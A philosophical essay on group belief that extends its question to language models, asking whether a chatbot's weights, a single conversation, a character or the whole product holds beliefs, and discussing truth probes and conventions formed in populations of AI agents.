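Deborah Tollefsen applies interpretivism to groups. On her view, an organization has whatever beliefs make the best sense of what it does. An interpreter would look at the tobacco company's accounts and legal advice as well as its advertisements. If it hires experts on cancer litigation and raises its insurance cover, she will conclude that it believes smoking is harmful and wants to hide this. If the court makes the roofer pay and treats his conduct as a breach in later cases, she will probably conclude that it believes he was liable.

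The accounts give different answers in the three cases.

| | Does the court believe the roofer is liable? | Does the company believe smoking is harmless? | Does the jury believe the defendant is guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summativism | No | No | Yes |
| Joint commitment (as Lackey understands it) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lackey's account | No | No | Yes |
| Interpretivism | Probably | No | Probably not |

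Interpretivism agrees best with what most people would say. One might also conclude that we have more than one concept of group belief, a possibility that *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) considers. An obvious worry is that questions that matter, such as whether Philip Morris lied, would then have no definite answer. The article discusses a similar worry about justification. Someone who accidentally poisons another person may be innocent of murder only if she was justified in believing the liquid was safe, so if there are several concepts of justification, her innocence may depend on which one we use. It replies that a concept usually has roles other than the one the objector picks out. Even if this is so, it doesn't help a jury decide whether the company committed fraud.

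The best objection to interpretivism is that it counts groups as believers too easily. We can make sense of the tobacco company's insurance policy by attributing a belief to the company, but we can also do so by attributing it to the directors, who certainly have it.

### Who hired Sally?

Rupert, who also criticized the argument about Otto's notebook, turns this into an argument against group beliefs in general. In everyday talk, we say that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert asks what this intention is supposed to explain. Perhaps it explains why Sally has received a job offer, an office key and payments into her bank account. But members of a hiring committee voted to offer her the job, someone in human resources sent the letter, and someone else arranged the payments. Once we know what these people thought and how they communicated,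 Microsoft's own intention has nothing left to explain.

He calls states cognitive if they contribute in a distinctive way to producing intelligent behaviour, and he argues as follows.

1. If nobody can show that groups' cognitive states explain anything distinctive, and there is no independent reason to think they exist, we should tentatively conclude that they don't.
2. Nobody has shown this, and there is no such reason.
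3. So we should tentatively conclude that groups have no cognitive states.

The argument also applies to groups that seem to solve a problem together. If 80 per cent of the food in an area is at one site and 20 per cent at another, a flock of birds often divides in roughly the same proportions. But a single great tit also divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found there. A hundred birds that each do this will spread out efficiently without the flock itself thinking.

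Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis object that neurons could in principle explain everything Sally does, yet we don't conclude that she has no beliefs. Rupert answers that Sally has first-person evidence of her mental states. He also distinguishes replacing psychology with neuroscience from cutting unnecessary items out of psychology. Neuroscience describes a different kind of thing and may miss patterns that psychology captures. An explanation of Microsoft's conduct by its employees' beliefs is already psychological, so attributing a belief to Microsoft only adds another psychological state.

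Block's colonist, whose body consists of tiny spaceships, makes this distinction look less important. The ships' crews have minds, so explaining her movements by what the crews intend would be psychological too. Yet she has beliefs, and a billion flight plans would tell us very little about why she eats lunch. What seems to matter is how awkward it would be to explain the whole by its parts, whether or not the parts have minds. This isn't awkward for a court of three judges, but it may be for a company with thousands of employees.

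In *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, Sprevak and Statham (2015) consider three measures of simplicity and deny that explanations in terms of individuals are simpler in any sense that counts against group minds.

Defenders of group beliefs add no new *kinds* of thing, because they attribute to Microsoft the same kind of state that its employees have. They argue that the number of *states* does not increase either, because it is already infinite. Someone who believes that her house has six rooms also believes that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight and so on. If Microsoft's employees have infinitely many beliefs, adding Microsoft's does not increase the total. Finally, the explanation need not be less *elegant*, and parts of it may be shorter. We can say that Microsoft retrieved something from its long-term memory without describing how an employee found a file, read it and told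 her colleagues.

The argument about the number of states is not convincing. By the same reasoning, we could suppose that an invisible spirit with beliefs lived in every office without making our theory less simple, since the building already contained infinitely many beliefs. Sprevak and Statham argue more convincingly that an explanation in terms of individuals must already describe how the company is organized. Someone who believes in group minds needn't add a new structure to this description, since she claims that the organization itself works like a mind. But Sprevak and Statham set aside whether Microsoft is similar enough to a thinker, and conclude only that we can't use simplicity to settle whether groups have minds.

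Christian List also argues for group agents from the practice of social science. Economists and other social scientists explain how firms behave in a market by treating them as agents with beliefs and desires, and we should provisionally accept the things that our best theories mention. Rupert replies that the economists' word "belief" may not refer to the kind of state that people have, just as "jade" refers to two different minerals. Firms don't do many of the things people do, such as posting dating profiles or putting their children to bed. If we wrote out a Ramsey sentence for human psychology and another for the theory of the firm, he expects only small fragments to match.

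Lewis would not require a perfect match, and Rupert admits that demanding all the quirks of human memory would be chauvinistic. Rupert proposes that two things are of the same kind if modest adjustments can turn a good model of one into a good model of the other, as when physicists add friction to the equation for a pendulum. But he doubts that groups would pass this test for cognition. A person can play chess, tell a joke and study for a medical exam, while the United States Supreme Court produces decisions and does little else. In the cases philosophers discuss, the members are nearly always more flexible than the group, whereas a person can do far more than any specialized part of her brain.

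Rupert's most relevant example is an appeal court whose judges all vote to uphold a conviction although none of them thinks the accused is guilty. One judge may feel bound by precedent, another may fear a riot, and a third may think the court's verdict should follow from its votes on the premises. These reasons explain why the court upheld the conviction, and adding that the court believes the accused is guilty would explain nothing more. We can say the same about the workers. None of them believes they should buy the guard, but they all believe they should do what their agreed procedure requires.

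So a view that no member holds is weaker evidence for a group mind than it seemed in the case of the cockpit. Someone who thinks the court itself has a belief could point out that a lawyer may be able to predict its next ruling from its earlier ones without knowing who will be sitting. This pattern is real and may survive the replacement of every judge. But the lawyer need not attribute a belief to the court to make the prediction. She relies on the judges to follow precedent, much as a railway passenger relies on the drivers to follow the timetable.

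### Holding something as a judge

It may be better to compare the court's view with what a person believes in a particular role. Pruss (2018), in *Groups and roles*, points out that a specific role is usually part of what makes a group the group it is. The American Philosophical Association exists for philosophy and an archery club for archery, but nobody is essentially an archer. He suggests comparing the Association's belief with what a man believes *as a father* or *as a philosopher*, rather than with what he believes outright. A man may believe that a film is excellent without believing it as a father, and likewise we can't infer that a group believes something just because its members do.

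A judge hearing a criminal case without a jury might read a confession that convinces her the defendant is guilty, but have to exclude it because the police obtained it illegally. She could then find the case not proved while still believing he is guilty. Nobody would explain this by suggesting that there is a second believer on the bench. Likewise, a difference between a jury's verdict and the jurors' beliefs does not show that the jury has a mind.

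The suggestion also helps with the roofer. In later cases, Judge 2 has to treat his conduct as a breach, although she voted the other way. If her colleagues also accept the ruling, all three hold as judges that he was liable, though two of them privately disagree. The tobacco company's directors rely on the link between smoking and cancer when they buy insurance, so they believe in it as directors, and the advertisements are lies. Other philosophers have developed similar ideas. Kallestrup's *Knowledge-Qua in Groups* examines what people know as members of a group whose roles are connected, and Schmitz's *From we-mode to role-mode* describes the positions people take as holders of an office, as when an official announces economic data.

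Pruss doesn't say what must be added to a belief for somebody to hold it as a father, but presents this as a question to investigate. It is also doubtful that what a judge holds as a judge is always a belief. Judge 2 reasons from the roofer's liability when she writes an opinion, but she wouldn't bet her own money on it, and at dinner she may tell her husband that the court got it wrong. A dispositionalist would say that she has only some of the dispositions of a believer, and only at work. In the workers' company, nobody would bet that the guard is worth the money. If the company believes it is, it does so in a much thinner sense than Inga believes the museum is on 53rd Street.

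Pagano's theory of groups fits Pruss's suggestion well. He proposes that a group is a plurality of functional roles within a larger social system, and that its members are the people who play them. On this view, a court is several judgeships, and the judges are not identical with it, just as Ines is not identical with the office of treasurer. This explains how a court can survive when its judges retire. It also explains how the philosophy department and the bowling team can be two groups with the same members, since giving seminars and bowling are different roles.

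Pagano calls his view functionalism, but it concerns what makes something a group and does not imply that groups have beliefs. He compares groups to thermostats, which are also defined by what they do. If anything, his view makes it harder to treat the court as a believer, because neither a single judgeship nor a set of them has an opinion about the roofer. The judges can have opinions, and so can their successors. Thirty years later, three new judges may read the ruling in the law reports and treat the roofer's conduct as a breach, though they have never met him or anyone who voted. If they overlooked the report, the ruling would still be in force, but nobody would hold, even as a judge, that he was liable.

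## A chatbot: the model, the conversation, the character or the whole product

A judge has opinions of her own, apart from the positions she takes as a judge. A chatbot can also speak in a role, but it is less clear that anything behind the role has an opinion.

Suppose a science museum has an app with two characters. Vera is a guide, and Brother Martin is a monk from the year 1300 who answers questions in the medieval gallery. The same language model generates what both of them say. When Noor asks Vera whether the Earth goes round the Sun, Vera says that it does. In another room, Noor's brother Sami asks Martin the same question, and Martin says that the Earth stands still and the Sun goes round it. If the app believed whatever its characters say, it would hold contradictory beliefs, so anyone who attributes beliefs here has to specify what holds them.

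### From predicting words to answering questions

A language model calculates how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. It turns every token in the text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Software then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this produces whole sentences.

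The weights are the numbers that determine how the model calculates. In pre-training, developers give the model passages of text and adjust the weights so that the word that actually comes next gets a slightly higher probability. In fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights again to favour the kind of answer people prefer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin 2026) points out that fine-tuning changes the same weights that store what the model has learned, so it does not add a removable filter. After training, the weights stay the same however many people use the chatbot.

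Developers turn a model that continues text into a chatbot by putting the user's question into a script that the user never sees. They do this because, as Shanahan (2022) explains in *Talking About Large Language Models*, a question followed directly by its answer is not a very likely piece of text, whereas the lines of a play are. The script describes a conversation between a person and a clever AI agent, gives a few sample exchanges, and ends where the agent's next line should start. The model then supplies that line. Fine-tuned models need less of this prompting, but developers can still turn one model into different characters, such as Vera or Martin, by changing the description of the speaker at the top of the script.

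Four things in the museum might have beliefs. The *weights* are the same for Noor, Sami and everyone else. A *conversation* is one exchange, such as Noor's, including its text so far and the calculations that continue it. A *character* is the speaker the words present, such as Vera. The *product* is the whole app, including the weights, the descriptions of both characters, any notes it saves about visitors, and tools for looking things up, such as the museum's calendar.

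Suppose Noor mentions that she has her baby with her, and that the museum has shut its planetarium today for repairs. The model, the conversation, the character and the whole product then differ in what they could believe.

| | Does the Earth go round the Sun? | Does Noor have her baby with her? | Is the planetarium shut today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | "Yes" after Vera's description, "no" after Martin's | No information | No information |
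| Noor's conversation | Yes | Yes, once she has said so | Yes, once the app has looked it up |
| Vera | Yes | Yes, but only when talking to Noor | Yes, once the app has looked it up |
| The product | Yes through Vera, no through Martin | Yes, if it saves a note | Yes, in the calendar |

The weights look like a poor candidate for what holds a chatbot's beliefs. They determine what the model would produce after any given text, much as Fodor's narrow content determines what a person would believe in any given community. But a tendency to say yes after one description and no after another is not a belief about the Earth, just as the hare's two conditional chances are not its fitness.

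This conclusion may not follow. A teacher who plays a monk in the school play also tends to deny on stage that the Earth moves, though she believes that it does. If something in the weights distinguishes truth from falsehood whichever character is speaking, the model might, like the teacher, believe something that its character denies.

### The bare model and the system around it

Shanahan opposes attributing beliefs to what he calls the bare-bones model, because it only predicts sequences of words. It may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. The model also predicts "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", and it makes no sense to say it knows that twinkle twinkle little. In his view, such a model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

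Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a system's training with the way the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people came to have true beliefs about at least some things. Keeping track of what is true might likewise help a model to predict text. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a model *could* track the truth.

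Shanahan does not think it is a mistake in principle to attribute beliefs to the whole system that contains the model. But he thinks a simple question-answering system has none, because it can't check its words against the world or against what other people say. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' interpretation that he thinks language models can never believe anything because they are just word predictors. He says he is interested in when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks it originally applied to creatures that find things out and then change what they do and say. If somebody asks whether a pot is full of water, for example, a person can go and look, then report back. A simple chatbot can't, but the word fits better as developers add vision, then the ability to retrieve web pages or run code, and finally a body.

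The museum's app is partway up this scale. If Noor asks about the planetarium, it looks at the calendar and answers accordingly. The product does this, not the weights, so Shanahan's reasons favour attributing beliefs to the product. The app can't check whether the Earth moves, but neither can Noor, who learned it at school. This doesn't matter, because Shanahan is describing what a system needs to have any beliefs at all, and he doesn't require it to check each one.

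### One conversation in ten data centres

Chalmers and Clark argued that Otto's notebook holds some of his beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the thing a user seems to be talking to is a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, something has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as we would a believer's, whether or not it really believes anything. He identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than with the abstract model or a piece of hardware. On this view, Noor has been talking to something with the quasi-belief that the Earth moves, and Sami to something with the quasi-belief that it doesn't.

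*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, objects that even ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users, although ELIZA seems to differ from a modern chatbot in more than degree. The post concludes that we will eventually have to decide whether a language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. That seems right, but the prefix "quasi-" is still useful in the museum case, because it lets us say that Noor's conversation differs from Sami's before we decide whether either involves a belief.

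Simon Goldstein has made a similar proposal about beliefs. He thinks we should attribute them to individual AI agents, which we can tell apart roughly by conversation. Looking for one set of beliefs that belongs to the whole model is misguided, in his view, because different conversations involve different characters. Conversation is only a rough guide, though. If Noor asks the app to write an argument between Vera and Martin, her one conversation will contain two speakers who disagree. She could also go back to an earlier message, change it and continue from there, which would leave two conversations with the same beginning.

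The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything with a mind lasts through even one conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his description of how a conversation is processed. A data centre in Vancouver might process Noor's first message, one in Virginia her second and one in Texas her third, so a conversation with ten exchanges might involve ten copies of the model. Only a written record connects the steps, and Birch does not think that is enough, just as a doctor who takes over a patient and reads the notes does not continue her predecessor's mental life.

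Keeling and Street answer that a new doctor has different memories and habits from the old one, whereas two copies of a model are exactly alike. If the second doctor had all the memories and dispositions of the first, she presumably would continue his mental life. They admit that this doesn't cover products that send harder questions to a larger model. So their main reply is that the character exists in the conversation and was never inside any copy of the model, much as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* is a role that several men take on in turn. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* makes the related point that computers around the world may track the contents of a customer's online shopping cart, but there is still one cart, and she can rely on it.

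The comparison with the cart answers Birch's worry about persistence, but a thing can persist without having beliefs, as a cart does. To show that Vera has beliefs, we also need a reason to think that the thing that persists is a believer.

### Does Brother Martin believe anything?

Keeling and Street give such a reason, based on Dennett's version of interpretivism. They argue that attributing beliefs to a character predicts what it will say better than a description of the model's workings would. They conclude that if interpretivism is true, characters plausibly have minds, but they don't argue that it is true. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have also applied interpretivism to language models.

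Keeling and Street begin with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next outburst from her desire for order at court. But he can predict it just as well from Roberta's ideas about the queen and her wish to keep the game going. This second explanation requires two minds instead of four, and it still works when someone steps out of character to argue about the rules. They conclude that interpretivists have good reason to deny that the queen and the bard have minds.

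A chatbot's character would fail in the same way if the model had a mind of its own, as Roberta does. Against this, they cite a finding by Marks and colleagues (2026) that outside dialogues between a user and an assistant, fine-tuned models behave much like models that have only been pre-trained. There, the models may output blocks of data that make no sense as the behaviour of someone with beliefs. This is some evidence that the model has no mind of its own, though a mind that showed itself only in dialogue would produce the same result.

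The character would also fail if the user were only imagining it. The Wilson in Keeling and Street's title is a volleyball with a painted face that a castaway called Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and each separately predicted what the ball would think, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything that could prove either wrong. But two visitors who expect Vera to call Pluto a planet will both find out from her answers if they are mistaken.

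But readers can be wrong about a character in a novel too. They may predict what the detective will say and discover in the next chapter that he says something else, although he believes nothing. Keeling and Street can answer that the novelist's mind explains this better than the detective's would. So their argument works only if we can't explain what a character says more simply by attributing the beliefs to something else.

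There may be one for Martin. Suppose Sami tells him to stop pretending and say whether the Earth really moves. If the reply is that the Earth does move and that the app is playing a medieval monk, we can predict both answers by supposing that a single assistant believes the Earth moves and plays Martin on request. The assistant is then to Martin what Roberta is to the queen. By Keeling and Street's standard, Martin would believe nothing, though the assistant might. If no request ever produced a different answer, Martin would be a better candidate for having beliefs.

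Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes three main views on attributing beliefs to language models. Some people regard the models as mindless machines and think such attributions are both false and inappropriate, often on the grounds that the models only predict words. Shevlin replies that we can describe a system's mechanism and still need psychology to explain what it does. Others think the attributions are literally false but useful, like talk about what a character in a novel wants. Shevlin calls this the mere roleplay view and thinks it is hard to maintain when companies design chatbots to seem human. He also finds it incomplete, because role-play normally requires someone who plays the role. He develops a third view, that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with states that resemble beliefs to a limited degree and along several dimensions.

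Treating belief as a matter of degree helps us compare Vera with Martin. Martin's claim that the Earth stands still may guide his other answers as reliably as Vera's view guides hers, but he may be much more likely to drop it when asked a serious question. But even a limited belief must belong to something, so we still have to choose between the character, the conversation and the app.

### Belief on the surface

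Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist who compares beliefs with personality traits, since being an extravert is just acting and reacting like one. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he also says that full belief involves tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise. He expects people to go on disagreeing about whether machines are conscious, so he introduces "belief\*" for a state that has the other features of belief. A language model believes\* a claim if it roughly meets the following conditions.

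1. It consistently affirms the claim in answer to a direct question.
2. It often affirms the claim when it is relevant to something else.
3. It rarely denies the claim or what obviously follows from it, and rarely professes ignorance.
4. It combines the claim with its other beliefs\* to reach new conclusions.
5. These tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence comes up.

The models that Schwitzgebel tried in early 2025 often failed. On 11 March, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27. Then it listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes the reverse. He accepts that models are much more consistent about well-known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Models have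 improved a great deal since then, so the manganese example has probably dated more than the waffle example.

Whether the five conditions hold depends on what "it" refers to. Vera meets them for the claim that the Earth moves, and Martin meets them for the claim that it doesn't, at least until Sami asks him to stop pretending. The weights don't meet them for either claim, because the answer changes with the description at the top of the script. The product doesn't meet them either, unless we can discount what it says through Martin.

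Schwitzgebel does allow exceptions, such as an actor who behaves oddly because she is preparing for a part. But to treat Martin as the performance and Vera as the normal case, we must already know which is which. We can look at how an actor behaves when the play is over, but every answer a language model gives continues some script. The closest it comes to behaving out of character is as the assistant, which is itself a character that fine-tuning has made the default.

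The same difficulty affects measurements of how sure a model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three methods. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability the model gives to the word "True". For example, if a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 out of 100 trials, the counting method gives a confidence of about 95 per cent.

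Keeling and Street think that researchers who report such figures generally mean them literally. They find it plausible, though unproven, that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that these methods may fail to measure them. The researchers themselves point out that a model might give sensible percentages merely by imitating a careful person.

The museum adds another. Suppose Vera says that the Earth goes round the Sun in 98 trials out of 100, and Martin says so in 2 out of 100. If we attribute all the answers to the model, its confidence is

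(98 + 2) ÷ 200 = 0.5

A person with 50 per cent confidence that the Earth moves would have no idea whether it does, but neither character has any doubt. People who report a model's confidence have usually measured the confidence of one character, most often the default assistant.

### Looking for belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead, because its behaviour is poor evidence. We can learn which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar for choosing correctly, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside the model, which nobody can do with a brain. They can look for an internal pattern that distinguishes true sentences from false ones, and test whether the model uses it when producing text.

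Researchers look for such marks with a probe, a separate program that receives some of the model's internal numbers but not the sentence itself. Real models have thousands of these numbers at each layer, but suppose there were only two, *a* and *b*, and that the probe calculated 2*a* − *b* and classified a sentence as true if the result was positive. If "The Earth goes round the Sun" produced the numbers (3, 1) and "The Sun goes round the Earth" produced (−2, 1), the results would be 5 and −5.

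Herrmann and Levinstein want such a mark to meet four criteria, each to a reasonable degree, before we call it a belief. The first is *accuracy*. The marks should mostly be right on questions where the model should know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does so well.

A probe's accuracy alone can mislead. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but none of their statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even after they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth.

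*Coherence* requires the marks to fit together logically and not to depend on wording. A model that marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. However, many things besides truth are coherent, such as what most Westerners believe. With Martin, a probe might find a consistent mark for what a monk in 1300 would have accepted.

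Herrmann and Levinstein use *uniformity* to mean that the model uses the same mark for every subject. Researchers could then develop a probe on sentences about cities and use it to find out what the model treats as true about job applicants. They admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience, since a model might use different marks of truth for different subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of such variation in 2023. The mark seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

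Finally, the model must *use* the mark in working out what to write. Researchers can test this by altering the mark. In the example with two numbers, subtracting (4, −2) from (3, 1) gives (−1, 3), and the probe's result changes from 5 to −5. If the model then says that the Earth stands still, this is evidence that it relied on the mark. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and compared its answers with and without such a change.

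Herrmann and Levinstein also imagine a less direct test, in which a model advises someone who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers reverse the model's mark for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" and it recommends the newspaper, the mark is working much like state *b* in the theory of rain and umbrellas. But in that theory, *b* combines with the believer's own wish to stay dry, while here the wish belongs to the person asking.

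None of this shows that any model meets all four criteria, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that one does. The failures they describe come from models of 2023 and earlier, so these failures are better evidence of how probes can go wrong than of what is inside a current chatbot.

### When the character changes

To decide between Vera, Martin and the weights, we would want to know whether the mark changes with the character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests this by giving a model a persona with the worldview of another historical period, then comparing what the model says in that persona with what it internally represents as true.

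If the mark for "The Earth goes round the Sun" still reads true while Martin denies it, the model is like the teacher in the school play, and we have some reason to look for one believer behind both characters. If the mark now reads false, we have found nothing in the model that conflicts with what Martin says, and a representationalist could say that he believes it, provided that the altered mark also guides his other answers. If the mark changes for some claims but not others, there may be no general answer.

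Earlier work leaves both possibilities open. According to the same paper, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent whether an answer will be correct before they produce it. This makes it more plausible that an internal state guides the answer, but a state can precede the answer without affecting it. Other researchers argued in 2025 that a prompt can change what a model believes. If so, a model that contradicts itself in two conversations need not be lying in either.

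Keeling and Street report that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotions in a model. These correspond to whichever emotion matters at a given point in a text and do not by themselves track any one individual's feelings. The model can still keep track of what the user and the assistant each feel by referring back to different points in the text.

Marks for truth might work in a similar way. When Vera tells Noor that medieval scholars put the Earth at the centre, the model has to represent their view as well as hers, and researchers reported in 2024 that models do represent the beliefs of others. A probe that picked up the scholars' view would not show what Vera thinks. So to interpret a probe, we need to know whose belief the state represents, and we may not be able to work that out from the numbers until we have decided how to divide the text among its speakers.

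### What the weights leave out

If researchers found a mark that met all four criteria and stayed the same whichever character was speaking, they would have good evidence of something like a belief about the Earth. That evidence would not extend to the planetarium, because training ended long before this morning's repairs began. Lin distinguishes three places where a product can keep information: the weights, the text the model is working on, and outside stores such as files and databases. The closure is only in the calendar until Noor asks about it, and then the app copies it into the text. If a curator entered the wrong day, Vera will mislead Noor however well the model distinguishes truth from falsehood.

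The weights and the product can also contain different information. The model may have learned from old web pages that the planetarium has 90 seats, while the app's files give the new number, 120. If a school asks to bring 100 pupils, the app accepts the booking. A researcher who tested the model without those files would get the answer 90 and wrongly predict that the app would turn the school away.

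*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses language agents, systems in which most of the relevant information is outside the weights. A language agent consists of a language model and files that record its observations, plans and goals in ordinary sentences. In 2023, Park and colleagues built some for a simulated town called Smallville. One, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, met all the other residents, invited them, asked what they would like to do and worked their suggestions into its plans.

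Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the agent's beliefs are sentences in its memory file. The program passes these sentences to the model when they are relevant. They argue that such agents have beliefs according to most dispositionalists and interpretivists. Schwitzgebel might count an unconscious agent of this kind as a borderline case.

The file is a lot like Otto's notebook, but the agent depends on it much more. Otto has many beliefs he never wrote down, and he had beliefs before he bought the notebook. The agent would still be planning the party if developers gave it a newer model that read the file in much the same way, but nothing would be planning a party if they kept the model and erased the file. So when we say the agent believes its neighbours are coming, we can't be talking about the model's weights.

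The museum's app is less unified than the agent in Smallville, since no plan runs through all its conversations. It may seem better to say that Vera believes the planetarium is shut, and that the calendar partly realizes her belief, as the notebook partly realizes Otto's. A member of staff who made the calendar entry also believes it, which explains why the entry is there.

But suppose a sensor detects a fault in the projector at six in the morning. Before any of the staff wake up, the app marks the planetarium as shut, moves the afternoon's bookings to the next day and orders a new lamp. Nobody has opened a conversation, so neither Vera nor Martin has said or done anything. No person's belief about the projector explains what happened. If anything then believes that the planetarium is shut, the product does. One could still doubt that the product believes it, because a thermostat also acts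 without anyone's involvement. The doubt would be weaker if the app had other ways of finding out about the projector and cancelled the order when a camera showed that the lamp was working.

### How much the choice of believer matters

Interpretivists have the least trouble with the four candidates, because their theory helps them choose. An interpreter can try several ways of dividing up the app and keep the one that predicts best. She might explain the answers about the Earth as coming from an assistant that sometimes plays Martin, and explain the changed bookings by attributing a belief to the whole product. Both explanations can be right, since they explain different things.

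Representationalists have to find a state with the right content and then see what uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* addresses both steps by examining whether language models have internal representations and whether they are disposed to act. Finding the state narrows the choice among the four candidates but doesn't settle it. The calendar entry is in the product but not in the weights. The mark for the Earth's motion, however, occurs in the model while the model is continuing Noor's conversation, as Vera, inside the app, so it can be attributed to any of the four.

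The choice matters most for dispositionalists, because a disposition must belong to something, and the weights, Noor's conversation, Vera and the app have different dispositions. Vera tends to say that the Earth moves, the app tends to say different things in different galleries, and only the app tends to move bookings at six in the morning. Schwitzgebel's conditions therefore give a clear result only once we have decided which of the four we are asking about. Looking inside the model won't help him decide, because on his view its internals matter only through the dispositions they support.

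The difference also matters in practice. If a visitor complains to a curator that the app thinks the planetarium is open, the curator needs to find out what the visitor means. Sami may have persuaded Vera of it as a joke, in which case a new conversation will fix it. But if the app itself is wrong, every visitor will hear the same thing until someone corrects the calendar.

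## Many AI agents acting together

The museum's app runs one language model for two characters. Developers can also run many copies of a model at once, called agents, give each its own task and memory, and let them interact. When a group of agents agrees on something or acts together, a claim about what "the agents" believe or want could refer to each of them, most of them or the group itself.

### Agreeing on a letter

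Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points, and if they differed, each lost 50. An agent's prompt listed the results of its own last five turns but contained no mention of a group, and agents earned points only for matching their current partner.

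Few pairs match at first. But an agent that has just matched nearly always repeats its letter, and one that has just failed to match nearly always changes it, so a letter that gets slightly ahead tends to spread until the whole group uses it. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2024 or earlier. Groups of every model except the oldest Llama settled on a letter within about 15 rounds.

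The more surprising result came from games with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier turns chose each letter about equally often, yet groups settled on one letter more often than the other. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues recorded what an agent running Llama 3.1 did after each possible history. It chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on its first turn, 48.7 per cent on its second and 56.3 per cent on its third. If it had played M and seen Q, then played Q and seen M, it chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.

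Once a group had settled on a letter, they also added agents that always gave the other one, to test how many it took to overturn the group's choice. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25 per cent.

### Whose preference is it?

A group can prefer M even though its members, tested alone, do not. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that the group's bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents, but their own figures show that it is possible, because the lopsided responses come from a single agent with a particular history. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) supports this. It replaces the live models with tables that give the probability of each choice after each history, and reports that groups of such tables behave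 very much like groups of live agents. If so, the agents' separate tendencies and the order in which they meet fully explain the group's preference, even though the group may seem to have a view of its own.

The preference for M is therefore a disposition of each agent. This is close to the social manifestation thesis, since an agent normally gets such a history only by playing with others. But a researcher can type the same history into the prompt of an agent that has never played with anyone, and that agent will respond the same way. Other agents usually bring out the disposition, as a hammer brings out a vase's fragility, but they are not part of what realizes it.

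When no letter has an advantage, chance decides which one wins, and no agent's disposition explains why it was M rather than Q. In that sense the outcome is a fact about the group. It still isn't a belief, because a letter can't be true or false, whereas an expectation that one's next partner will say M can be. Lewis argued in a 1969 book that people keep to a convention because each expects the others to. On that account, a convention requires the members to have beliefs but not the group, which has no next partner to make guesses about.

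The stubborn agents illustrate the difference. When an ordinary agent keeps meeting partners who say Q, it has good evidence that the next one will too, so it switches its own letter to Q. The group also changes, but without having discovered anything about Q.

The agents may not have even these beliefs. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the naming game with twelve models small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, and ten of them formed conventions. With five models, the agents matched on every one of the first twenty turns, before most of them could have learned anything from one another. They had all seen the ten names in the same order and picked the first. When each agent got its own random order, those five models still reached agreement, but only after 75 to 129 turns. Bin Tareaf concludes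 that the agents share a preference among the names and also do some negotiating.

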